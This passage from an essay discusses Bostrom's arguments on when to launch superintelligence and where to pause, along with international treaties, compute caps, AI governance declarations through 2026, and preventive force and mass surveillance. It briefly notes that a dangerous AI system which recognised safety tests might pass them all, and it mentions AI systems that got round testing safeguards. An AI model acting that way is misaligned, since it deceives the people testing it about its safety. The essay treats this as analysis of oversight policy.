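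His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average if it is never launched. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching now increases expected lifespan when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

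Most people would rather wait a while than accept a risk like that, so he also calculated the best delay. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. People should launch when the risk has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, it is best to launch once the risk is down to about 19%. That means a delay of eight months from a starting risk of 20%, and a little over nine years from 50%. An early launch is favoured when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk very little.

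This model exaggerates how many people a short delay would kill. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The true rate is lower because most people are not yet old. With the present rate in his formula, the answer changes considerably:

| What counts | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait from a starting risk of 20% |
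|---|---|---|
| Survival of humanity, with other existential risks at 0.1% a year | about 1% | 29 years |
| Lifespan of people now alive, with 2.5% dying each year | about 19% | 8 months |
| Lifespan of people now alive, at the present death rate | about 6% | 11 years |

The last figure is slightly too long, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. A delay of about ten years is much longer than a few months, but it is still far shorter than the delay that best protects humanity's survival, so Bostrom's main point holds.

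Bostrom also considered more realistic preferences. A project with a 50% risk and no safety progress should launch at once if people value all future years equally, but never if they value each year 3% less than the one before. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, the best launch date moves earlier again.

The old, the ill and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. By the same formula, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year would launch at any risk below about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to give everyone, so getting it this year instead of next would add almost nothing to their lifespan. Bostrom argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore favour an earlier launch.

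The case for developing superintelligence quickly would be weaker if there were another way to extend life. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. He thinks this scenario is more plausible if AI develops slowly, but he does not estimate how likely it is. According to the earlier guide to his 2014 book, anyone with a reasonable chance of a very long life should be careful about trading safety for speed, because they personally have so much to lose.

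In the LessWrong discussion, readers asked why *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gave so much space to existing people. Bostrom answered that he would not argue this was the correct point of view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He has left the analysis for future generations to a later paper, which he says might never get written.

### Where to put the pause

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pausing briefly before they scale it up and deploy it. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, because researchers will be able to study the real system and use its abilities to help them. In his model, progress on safety is very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and then slows down. The best pause usually lasts between a few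 months and a few years.

The windfall is an assumption, and anyone who doubts that lessons from weaker or confined systems will carry over to a fully deployed one has little reason to accept it. His model of safety testing also assumes that a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. If a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time, a run of passes is good evidence of safety, but a dangerous system that recognized the tests might pass them all.

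Bostrom also considers who would carry out a pause. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because this requires no new authority and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that the lead is now only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but might push the work into military programmes. An international ban could last longer still, and might become permanent. Any pause could also come too early and leave people unwilling to try again, or allow better chips and algorithms to accumulate and make progress more abrupt afterwards. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

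### Stop, slow down or hurry

Yudkowsky and Soares want an indefinite worldwide ban. According to Bostrom, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically enhanced geniuses. This would keep the 2002 programme's recommendation to make people smarter, but put it before AI.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, asks for less. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group's members do not think people can prevent superintelligence, but want to delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready. If safety improved by 10% a year, a 14-year delay would cut a 20% risk from the transition to superintelligence to under 5%, while other existential risks, at 0.1% a year, would add about 1.4%. The delay would then clearly improve humanity's chance of survival. If safety improved by only 0.5% a year, the delay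 would barely break even.

Four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco judge to immediately stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Public Citizen announced the case on 12 November in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), and cite the companies' own warnings that AI might destroy humanity. Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that they object that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". This objection directly challenges the first of Bostrom's reasons from 2002. But an order against five American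 companies would not bind Chinese ones, so it would probably delay superintelligence by less than it delayed those five.

Other people would build superintelligence soon, but with safeguards. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, described proposals for managing AI systems that do AI research without stopping them. They include more openness about such research, faster work on ways to verify what developers are doing, and a longer American lead, which would give the United States more time to deal with the risks. A longer lead could also allow a pause of the kind Bostrom prefers, if the leader uses it for one. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had summarized Bostrom's paper in *Import AI 445* in February, commenting that slowing down might make sense at the very end but is risky.

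People who think delay is more harmful point to different harms. Andreessen cites the lives AI could save. President Trump wants rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China, though Swenson reports that he has been open to more guardrails. Trump's argument concerns who should have superintelligence first, and it would do little to persuade someone who expected superintelligence to kill its owners too. Some chief executives of leading AI companies now say they support slowing down so that safety measures can catch up.

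A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so a pause may have to be shared. Bostrom thinks that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear, both sides might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest AI centres were idle. A pause that applied only to releases would give safety researchers much less time than it appeared to, because companies could still use unreleased models to help write their successors.

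## An international framework against existential risks

Rival countries that pause together need an agreement and a way to check that everyone keeps it. In 2002 Bostrom wanted a standing framework for such agreements, covering all kinds of existential risk. He hoped countries would share the cost fairly, but he would accept any system that provided roughly the right amount of protection.

Sharing the cost was easier than getting every country to take part, and many existential risks would remain even if most countries acted responsibly at home. Bostrom asked whether anyone would be safer if most countries passed and enforced laws against a destructive form of nanotechnology but a few less scrupulous ones went ahead with it. He also doubted that the majority could always pay the others to join, even when every country would be better off if all signed a treaty.

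Bostrom proposed no organization, voting rule or budget, and left open which policies would lead to the international security system he wanted. The right design depends largely on the danger, because a framework that suits asteroids would be little use against a weapon that many countries can build.

### Whose efforts count

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by whose efforts determine the result. The last column of the table shows how much protection the world would get if three countries made efforts of 9, 5 and 1.

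| Kind of public good | Protection depends on | Example | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The country that does most | Deflecting an asteroid | 9 |
| Aggregate effort | All countries' efforts added together | Limiting climate change | 15 |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Eradicating polio | 1 |

Bostrom noted in 2013 that any country with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole world. It might do so out of self-interest, because if the defence costs 10 and reduces that country's own expected losses by 30, the country gains even if it pays for everything. But several capable countries may each wait for another to go first. NASA needed no treaty in 2022 when it tested changing a small asteroid's orbit by flying a spacecraft into it, and the test succeeded.

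Managing climate change requires many more participants, since every country's emissions add to the total. Bostrom thought it might take an overwhelming majority of industrialized and industrializing countries. A country that stays out makes the problem worse but does not undo what the others have done.

Polio can spread again from any country that still has the virus. These countries generally want to get rid of it, so richer ones can help by paying for vaccines. Containing a dangerous technology also depends on the least careful country, but that country may be rich and capable but unwilling. Barrett puts agreements about what states ought not to do in a separate category, mutual restraint. These agreements are harder to keep, because a state that breaks one may gain an advantage over those that don't.

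The choice can take the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building the weapon whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither built it. Barrett (1999) points out that states with no authority above them may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for all, and that they cannot sustain it if they play the game only once. When the game repeats, each side can threaten to retaliate in the next round. That threat doesn't work if a disaster would leave no next round, so other states would have to detect a violation and respond before anyone finished the weapon.

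Bostrom wrote in 2013 that a single defector could cancel the benefits of cooperation. How far this is true depends on the defector. Suppose 20 countries can make a technology that could kill everyone, and the chance that somebody releases it is 10% in a country without controls and 0.5% in a country with strict controls.

| Countries with strict controls | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
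| 10 | 67% |
| 19 | 18% |
| 20 | 10% |

One ordinary hold-out nearly doubles the risk, but a treaty among the other 19 countries is still well worth having. If the hold-out had a 90% chance of releasing the technology, however, the risk would be 91% no matter how careful the others were. A treaty that most countries sign is therefore useful unless the countries that refuse are also the most dangerous.

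### The last signature

Bostrom's point about bargaining applies even to countries that would all gain from a treaty. Suppose ten countries would each gain 10, or 100 in all, but the treaty is worthless unless all ten sign. If they keep their equal shares, every country has a reason to join. But once nine have signed, the whole 100 depends on the tenth. It could demand 85 from the others, which would give it 95 and leave the other nine 5 to share, still slightly better for them than no treaty.

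Every country can see this, so each would like to sign last. If each holds out for 60, their demands add up to 600, six times what there is to share. They may end up with nothing, although they all understand the situation and none wants the disaster. Even a little stubbornness can prevent agreement. If each country has a 90% chance of accepting an equal share, the chance that all ten accept is about 35%, and with 20 countries it is 12%.

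Paying irresponsible governments to give up dangerous projects creates further problems. A government that would close its laboratory for 15 can claim that it needs 50, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is exaggerating. If the payments become known, careful governments also have a reason to start a dangerous project so that they can be paid to give it up.

Something like this happened with the treaty that bans all nuclear test explosions. It opened for signature in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Several of them, including the United States, China and India, have not. The treaty has probably still helped, since only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025.

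Negotiators can avoid the problem by letting a treaty take effect with fewer members and giving those members something that outsiders lack. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. From 1990, richer members also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Countries that joined late did limited harm because ozone loss is slow, but the harm might not be so limited with self-replicating weapons.

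### An authority strong enough to be dangerous

A world government could make hold-outs obey. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom described a long trend in that direction, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organizations. He thought the trend might eventually produce a "singleton", a world order, possibly democratic, with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

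But he also thought some future dangers might require every state to monitor every significant group or individual in its territory. In a footnote, he accepted that global coordination strong enough to watch everyone, or to censor dangerous information indefinitely, would itself create very significant existential risks.

A world authority would therefore have to reduce other risks by more than it added. Suppose it cut the chance of extinction over the next century from 5% to 1%. If it had a 2% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the total existential risk would fall to about 3%, but if that chance were 5%, the total would rise to about 6%. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of tyranny before the authority exists.

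Even a benevolent world state might spend too little on protection. It would stop countries from waiting for each other to pay, but most people who would benefit from humanity's survival have not been born. Bostrom supposed that they would gladly pay the present generation enormous sums if they could.

### One danger at a time

Governments have not created the general framework that Bostrom wanted, but they have cooperated on individual subjects, with very uneven results. After UN recommendations in 2013, astronomers and space agencies set up one group to share warnings of dangerous asteroids and another to plan missions against them. This was fairly easy because the members did not have to give anything up.

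Biological weapons have been harder to control. The convention banning them took effect in 1975 without inspectors, and in July 2001, months before Bostrom's paper appeared, the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does have inspectors, and nearly every country belongs to it. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, but this did not end the convention.

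World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 without the United States, which was leaving the organization. The 2015 Paris climate agreement lets each country choose its own emissions target. Countries join such treaties partly because the obligations are light.

This piecemeal approach lets experts on asteroids act without waiting for diplomats to agree about viruses. However, governments had no body ready to deal with a new danger when AI began to advance quickly.

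### Summits, panels and models for an agency

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, argued there that global oversight of AI should follow the principles of the UN Charter, according to UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023). South Korea, France and India held later summits. Companies made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, but at the Paris summit of February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement.

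Meanwhile, UN members adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, then set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres called the compact the first universal agreement on the governance of AI, in a speech reproduced in UNDG's *Great Power, Greater Responsibility*. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", on its own or through malicious users. Governments met in Geneva on 6–7 July for the first dialogue, to discuss how to set rules. GDN Online reported that they did not intend to draw up a treaty.

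A panel cannot force anyone to stop building anything, but it may still be useful. Disputes about restricting AI are often about how large the risk is, as the one between More and Yudkowsky was, so shared evidence might settle some of them before negotiations begin.

Other people have proposed agencies with real powers, usually modelled on either the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or CERN. The IAEA's inspectors check that countries with nuclear power do not divert material into weapons. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) notes that Guterres supported a similar organization for AI in 2023. CERN is a European physics laboratory that many countries fund and share. A CERN for AI would develop advanced systems in one joint project, so that its members would not have to race each other.

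Each model addresses a different part of the bargaining problem. An inspectorate reassures countries that their rivals are not cheating, but it offers little to a government that wants the technology. A joint project can reserve its benefits for members, which gives hesitant countries a reason to join. But the project would also build the dangerous system, and an international team might be no better than a company at making it safe.

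Nuclear inspectors look for uranium and plutonium, and the nearest equivalent for AI is a large collection of specialized chips. Miotti and Wasil proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train a model, borrowing principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, treats computing power as a first filter for finding models that may be dangerous. The proposed treaties generally set these limits lower than existing laws do.

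### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from MIRI, the institute that Soares leads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) contains the full text of a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

Scher and colleagues would begin with the United States and China, which would form an executive council and bring in other countries later. This makes the first bargain much simpler, because two governments have to agree instead of nearly 200. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The halt would also have to extend beyond the two countries before long, because if both stopped without enforcing it elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple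 of years.

The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model:

| Operations in a training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Banned |

Under the ban, nobody could repeat even the training of R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, because it took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could still use existing models.

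To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and track new ones. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, satellite and other intelligence, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblower reports. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. If each H100 did 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly half its rated speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small hidden group of chips could therefore train a medium-sized model without approval, but could not quickly train a banned one.

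That protection would wear away if research continued. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After a little over four years, a run of 10^22 operations could match the ability that took 10^24 at the start. Developers could then match today's banned models without asking anyone, in about two weeks, on 16 chips. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, but lowering it would mean monitoring more and smaller machines, and eventually ordinary home computers might be dangerous.

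For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. This part of the treaty most resembles the close monitoring of individuals that worried Bostrom. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse this monitoring, but expect a race to build superintelligence to be worse, since it might leave one to ten people in control of the result. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and somebody can control it, but weaker if AI progress would have slowed anyway, because the surveillance would then exist without having prevented anything.

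Countries that refused to join would face export controls, then sanctions, and perhaps stronger measures to disrupt their work. These threats might lead a hold-out to demand less, though they would work much better against a small country than against either of the two founders.

Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025, but admit that the political will did not exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions later. Delay makes the task harder. The treaty mainly limits training, but they warn that once someone has trained an AI that can do much of the work of AI research, a treaty must also control how people run it. Companies were already using AI agents for some research in 2026.

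### The position in December 2026

The hacking incidents of summer 2026 made governments more willing to discuss binding rules. On 21 September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their statement, reproduced in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) notes that the proposal resembled one from Anthropic and that the United States had not joined.

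Eight days later, President Trump and AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) described the accord as mainly self-regulation. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These commitments are voluntary, but because they have a deadline, outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have kept them.

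President Macron of France gathered support for a broader declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

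Developers who signed the Paris Call promised to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. They promised to support outside testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies also agreed to share warnings of serious incidents and to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and it does lack deadlines and common limits on risk. No Chinese company is on the American or French list, so neither agreement covers the rivals that American companies most often cite as a reason to continue development.

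At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, The Express Tribune reported in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to verify risks and that companies must be accountable, Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

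Participants in Barbados also proposed regional pools of chips that poorer countries could use. If access depended on accepting safety rules, the pools could encourage countries to accept them, as trade and payments did for the Montreal Protocol. The United States and China would not have this incentive, because they have plenty of chips or can make their own.

Britain hopes to reach those two countries through the G20, a group of large economies to which both belong. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 works by consensus and does not make law, so either government could block the compact, and one that signed could ignore it without breaking a treaty.

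None of these declarations and proposals from 2026 is legally binding. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it binds only states that ratify it and leaves out national defence. The rules with the most force come from domestic and European law. The United States requires licences for advanced chips in some foreign data centres. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the EU can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Act applies to American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, but it largely doesn't cover models that companies keep for their own use. The Paris Call does cover such models, but it applies only to companies that chose to sign and sets no penalty for breaking the commitment.

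## Preemptive force and surveillance

A voluntary agreement cannot stop a government that refuses to join it. Bostrom thought in 2002 that if such a government was close to building something that could kill everyone, other countries should be ready to stop it by force. This recommendation has probably alarmed more people than any of his other five.

### The assembler scenario

Bostrom argued from his nanotechnology scenario, in which a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, others are close behind and no defence is ready. If nobody intervenes, the technology will spread to "rogue nations" and hate groups, and perhaps to lone psychopaths, until somebody destroys the biosphere. Other countries therefore have to stop the spread until a defence is in place, which they do in three steps:

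1. They agree on rules for assemblers, with thorough monitoring. The rules limit what people do with the machines for the time being, without necessarily banning them.
2. They put pressure on any country that refuses to join.
3. If all persuasion fails, they threaten force or use it.

Bostrom argued that national sovereignty should not rule out preemptive force. He considered it an act of aggression for a country to develop a hazardous technology without enough regulation, even if it had attacked nobody, because this would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

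This is plausible as a comparison of risks within the scenario. But a government can still close a laboratory it has opened, whereas it cannot recall a missile in flight. The claim is also awkward for whoever enforces it, because the country that started the danger by building the first assembler may well lead the coalition that forbids others to build one.

Bostrom argued that the intervention should use only as much force as it takes to reduce the threat to an acceptable level. He added that the coalition might compensate the people of the offending country, most of whom would bear little blame for their leaders' decision. He also thought the public should debate preemptive action in advance, so that democracies do not wait for a demonstration of the danger before acting. He did not say who decides what level of threat is acceptable, or what to do if the offending country has nuclear weapons.

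In September 2002, six months after the paper came out, President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy argued that the United States should adapt the idea of an "imminent threat" to terrorists and rogue states with weapons of mass destruction. It said the country might act first even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Nothing suggests that Bostrom influenced the strategy, but both documents used "preemptive" in the same broadened sense.

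### Why this is preventive force

The classic legal test for striking first comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and burned the ship, which had been supplying rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that a need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

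Bostrom's coalition would fail this test because it has had time to negotiate, apply pressure and make threats. The country it attacks may not intend to hurt anyone, since the danger could come from an accident or from whoever gets the technology next. Such an attack would be preventive force. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom called for "decisive preventive action", which he expected to have moral and economic costs.

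The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with two main exceptions: self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" and action authorized by the Security Council. The Council can respond to a threat to the peace before any attack, so it could make Bostrom's intervention legal. In 2004 it required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, which resembles his first step. But Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto a resolution, so the Council could not authorize force against any of them.

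Supporters of a looser rule can reply that the *Caroline* test suits armies, which take time to assemble and which a victim can still resist at the last moment. A victim may not be able to resist a self-replicating weapon that late.

Michael Walzer, a political philosopher, had already proposed a looser standard in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He would let a state strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel met these conditions when it attacked Egypt's air force in 1967. Waiting would also greatly increase the danger from Bostrom's reckless country, but that country might not intend to injure anyone.

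In 2004 the philosopher David Luban objected to a general right of preventive war, mainly because any state that feared a growing rival could claim it, which would give the rival more reason to attack first. He allowed a narrow exception for the likely victims of a rogue state, meaning one with a militaristic and violent ideology, a record of acting on it, and growing power to do harm. The exception would not cover a careless laboratory in a peaceful democracy, though an accident there could kill as many people as a rogue state's attack.

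The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane defended preventive force that year, provided that those who use it are held accountable. A government would have to present its evidence to the Security Council before attacking. If the Council blocked the attack, the government could appeal to a coalition of democracies. Impartial investigators would examine the case afterwards, and a government that had attacked without good reason would face penalties. Council members who had wrongly blocked an attack would also be held accountable.

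This gives Bostrom's scheme the judge it lacks. But existential risks make the penalties one-sided, because nobody would be left to punish those who had wrongly blocked action. A government could be punished only for attacking too readily, and even that mistake might be hard to prove, since the attack would destroy much of the evidence.

### False alarms

Bostrom's scenario assumes that everyone knows which country has the assembler and what it can do. Suppose instead that intelligence agencies suspect 1,000 programmes worldwide, of which 2% are lethal, and that they flag 90% of the lethal ones but also 10% of the harmless ones.

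| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal programmes | 18 | 2 |
| Harmless programmes | 98 | 882 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged programmes, or about 16%, are lethal. A coalition that attacked all of them would hit more than five harmless programmes for each lethal one, and would still miss two lethal ones. If each lethal programme were certain to destroy the world, the attacks would achieve nothing, because the two that were missed would still destroy it. If each had a 10% chance of doing so, the attacks would cut the total risk from 88% to 19%. Somebody who cared only about human survival would favour the attacks in the second case, even though 98 of them would hit people who had done nothing dangerous.

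If a second source were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, the share of lethal programmes would rise to 62% among those that both sources flagged.

That proviso failed in Iraq. Before the invasion of March 2003, the American and British governments said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. The American claim about mobile biological laboratories relied heavily on one defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence would not let the CIA question before the war. Officials repeated his story in several documents, which made it look better supported than it was. He later admitted he had made it up. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that it had found no stockpiles and that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. By then the country was in a conflict that went on to kill well over 100,000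 civilians.

The lead-up to the Iraq war resembled Bostrom's three steps. The Security Council demanded disarmament, inspectors went in, and the United States threatened force and then used it. Walzer opposed the invasion, arguing that inspections, an embargo and no-fly zones were already containing Iraq, and he was right about the weapons. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, had said that she did not want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud. Bostrom's warning against waiting for a demonstration is the same kind of argument. It is a good one when the evidence of danger is strong, but it also makes weak evidence seem good enough.

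In his 2013 paper, Bostrom warned that people might use talk of existential risk to excuse "self-serving aggressive action", but the 2002 section on force contains no such warning. Preparing the public in advance, as he wanted, would help a government with a bad case for force as much as one with a good case.

### Watching everyone

Surveillance could reduce both kinds of error by providing better information. In 2002 Bostrom wanted surveillance because it would make regulations easier to enforce. In a footnote he endorsed the science fiction writer David Brin's idea of "two-way transparency", in which people can also watch the agencies that watch them. Such transparency might have let outsiders expose Curveball. It would be harder to apply to a laboratory with designs for a doomsday weapon, because anyone who could check the evidence might learn the designs.

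Surveillance became central in Bostrom's 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis. The paper used a lower threshold than existential disaster, which it called "devastation". This means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or something as bad, such as the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom thought some technology might eventually make devastation almost certain in a world where states can't reliably stop individuals, nobody can reliably stop states, and a few people want to destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He left open whether such a technology exists, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that none does.

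He described two general remedies. Preventive policing would deal with weapons that individuals can make, by catching people while they are still preparing. Global governance would deal with threats from states, for example when each gains by striking first. One remedy can work against the other, because a government with tighter control of its own people may also be better at fighting wars.

Bostrom imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" as an extreme form of preventive policing. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI systems monitor the recordings and flag anything suspicious to an official, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. Other people and AI systems monitor the officials, but this oversight comes from inside the system and is much weaker than Brin's idea. Bostrom estimated that the system would cost about $140 per person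 a year, less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If the surveillance system caught 99.9% of them and wrongly accused one innocent person in 10,000, it would miss eight plotters and accuse 800,000 innocent people, about 100 for each real plotter. He guessed that the public would support jailing innocent people at coincidentally the same ratio, a hundred for every plotter, after a few cities had been destroyed.

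A false alarm that leads only to a call from an official does far less harm than a mistaken air strike. But the number of innocent people accused for each real plotter depends heavily on how many plotters there are. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If only one person in a billion does, the same system would accuse 100,000 innocent people for each real plotter. It would catch eight plotters, whom ordinary detectives might have found. The essay also questions the assumption that technology will keep advancing.

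Bostrom also mentioned narrower measures. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in some biology laboratories, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machines that make it. These measures cover only dangers that somebody has foreseen, but they don't require people to wear cameras around their necks. He favored considering the broader system early because the world may not act in time once it sees the danger. Both sides in the Cold War knew that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament.

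Bostrom's 2019 paper does not call anyone an aggressor, but it still allows for force. He wrote that if one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it refused because its constitution protected their privacy. He compared it to a failed state that shelters pirates. He added that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, it would be sufficient for one superpower to become strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

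### Torres and the lunatic in Germany

The philosopher Émile Torres, co-author of the history *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, is the best-known critic of these ideas. In essays published in 2021, Torres objected that Bostrom had supported preemptive violence, urged people to take global surveillance seriously, and argued that tiny reductions in existential risk are worth more than billions of lives. Torres feared that somebody in power might combine these claims.

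In an example from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, quoted by Torres, the CIA tells the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one in a million chance of succeeding. Using Bostrom's conservative figure of 10^16 future lives, that chance is equivalent to ten billion deaths. A president who accepted this arithmetic might decide to kill all of Germany's about 83 million people to stop the weapon.

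Bostrom's text does not support that decision. He proposed force only where inaction would lead to existential catastrophe "with high probability", and only as much force as necessary. A nuclear attack on Germany would also create a much greater risk of catastrophe than one in a million. A commenter on the forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complained that critics often misread Bostrom on surveillance. According to the commenter, Bostrom says only that mass surveillance would be necessary if a certain kind of weapon existed, and he goes on to discuss the disadvantages.

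The reply is correct about what Bostrom wrote. He gave no overall judgement on surveillance or world government, and said he had largely left out the arguments against them because they were already well known. But a reader could fairly take him to be encouraging them, because he called the protection they offer a "considerable reason" to create them and warned that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the weapon did.

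Torres is more persuasive in arguing that the arithmetic of future lives places few limits on force. It doesn't produce a rule about high probability or minimum force, so Bostrom had to add those limits from ordinary morality. An official who took the arithmetic more seriously than the limits would find little in it to rule out a terrible decision, except the risk that the decision could itself cause extinction.

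### Air strikes on data centres

In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the pause was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

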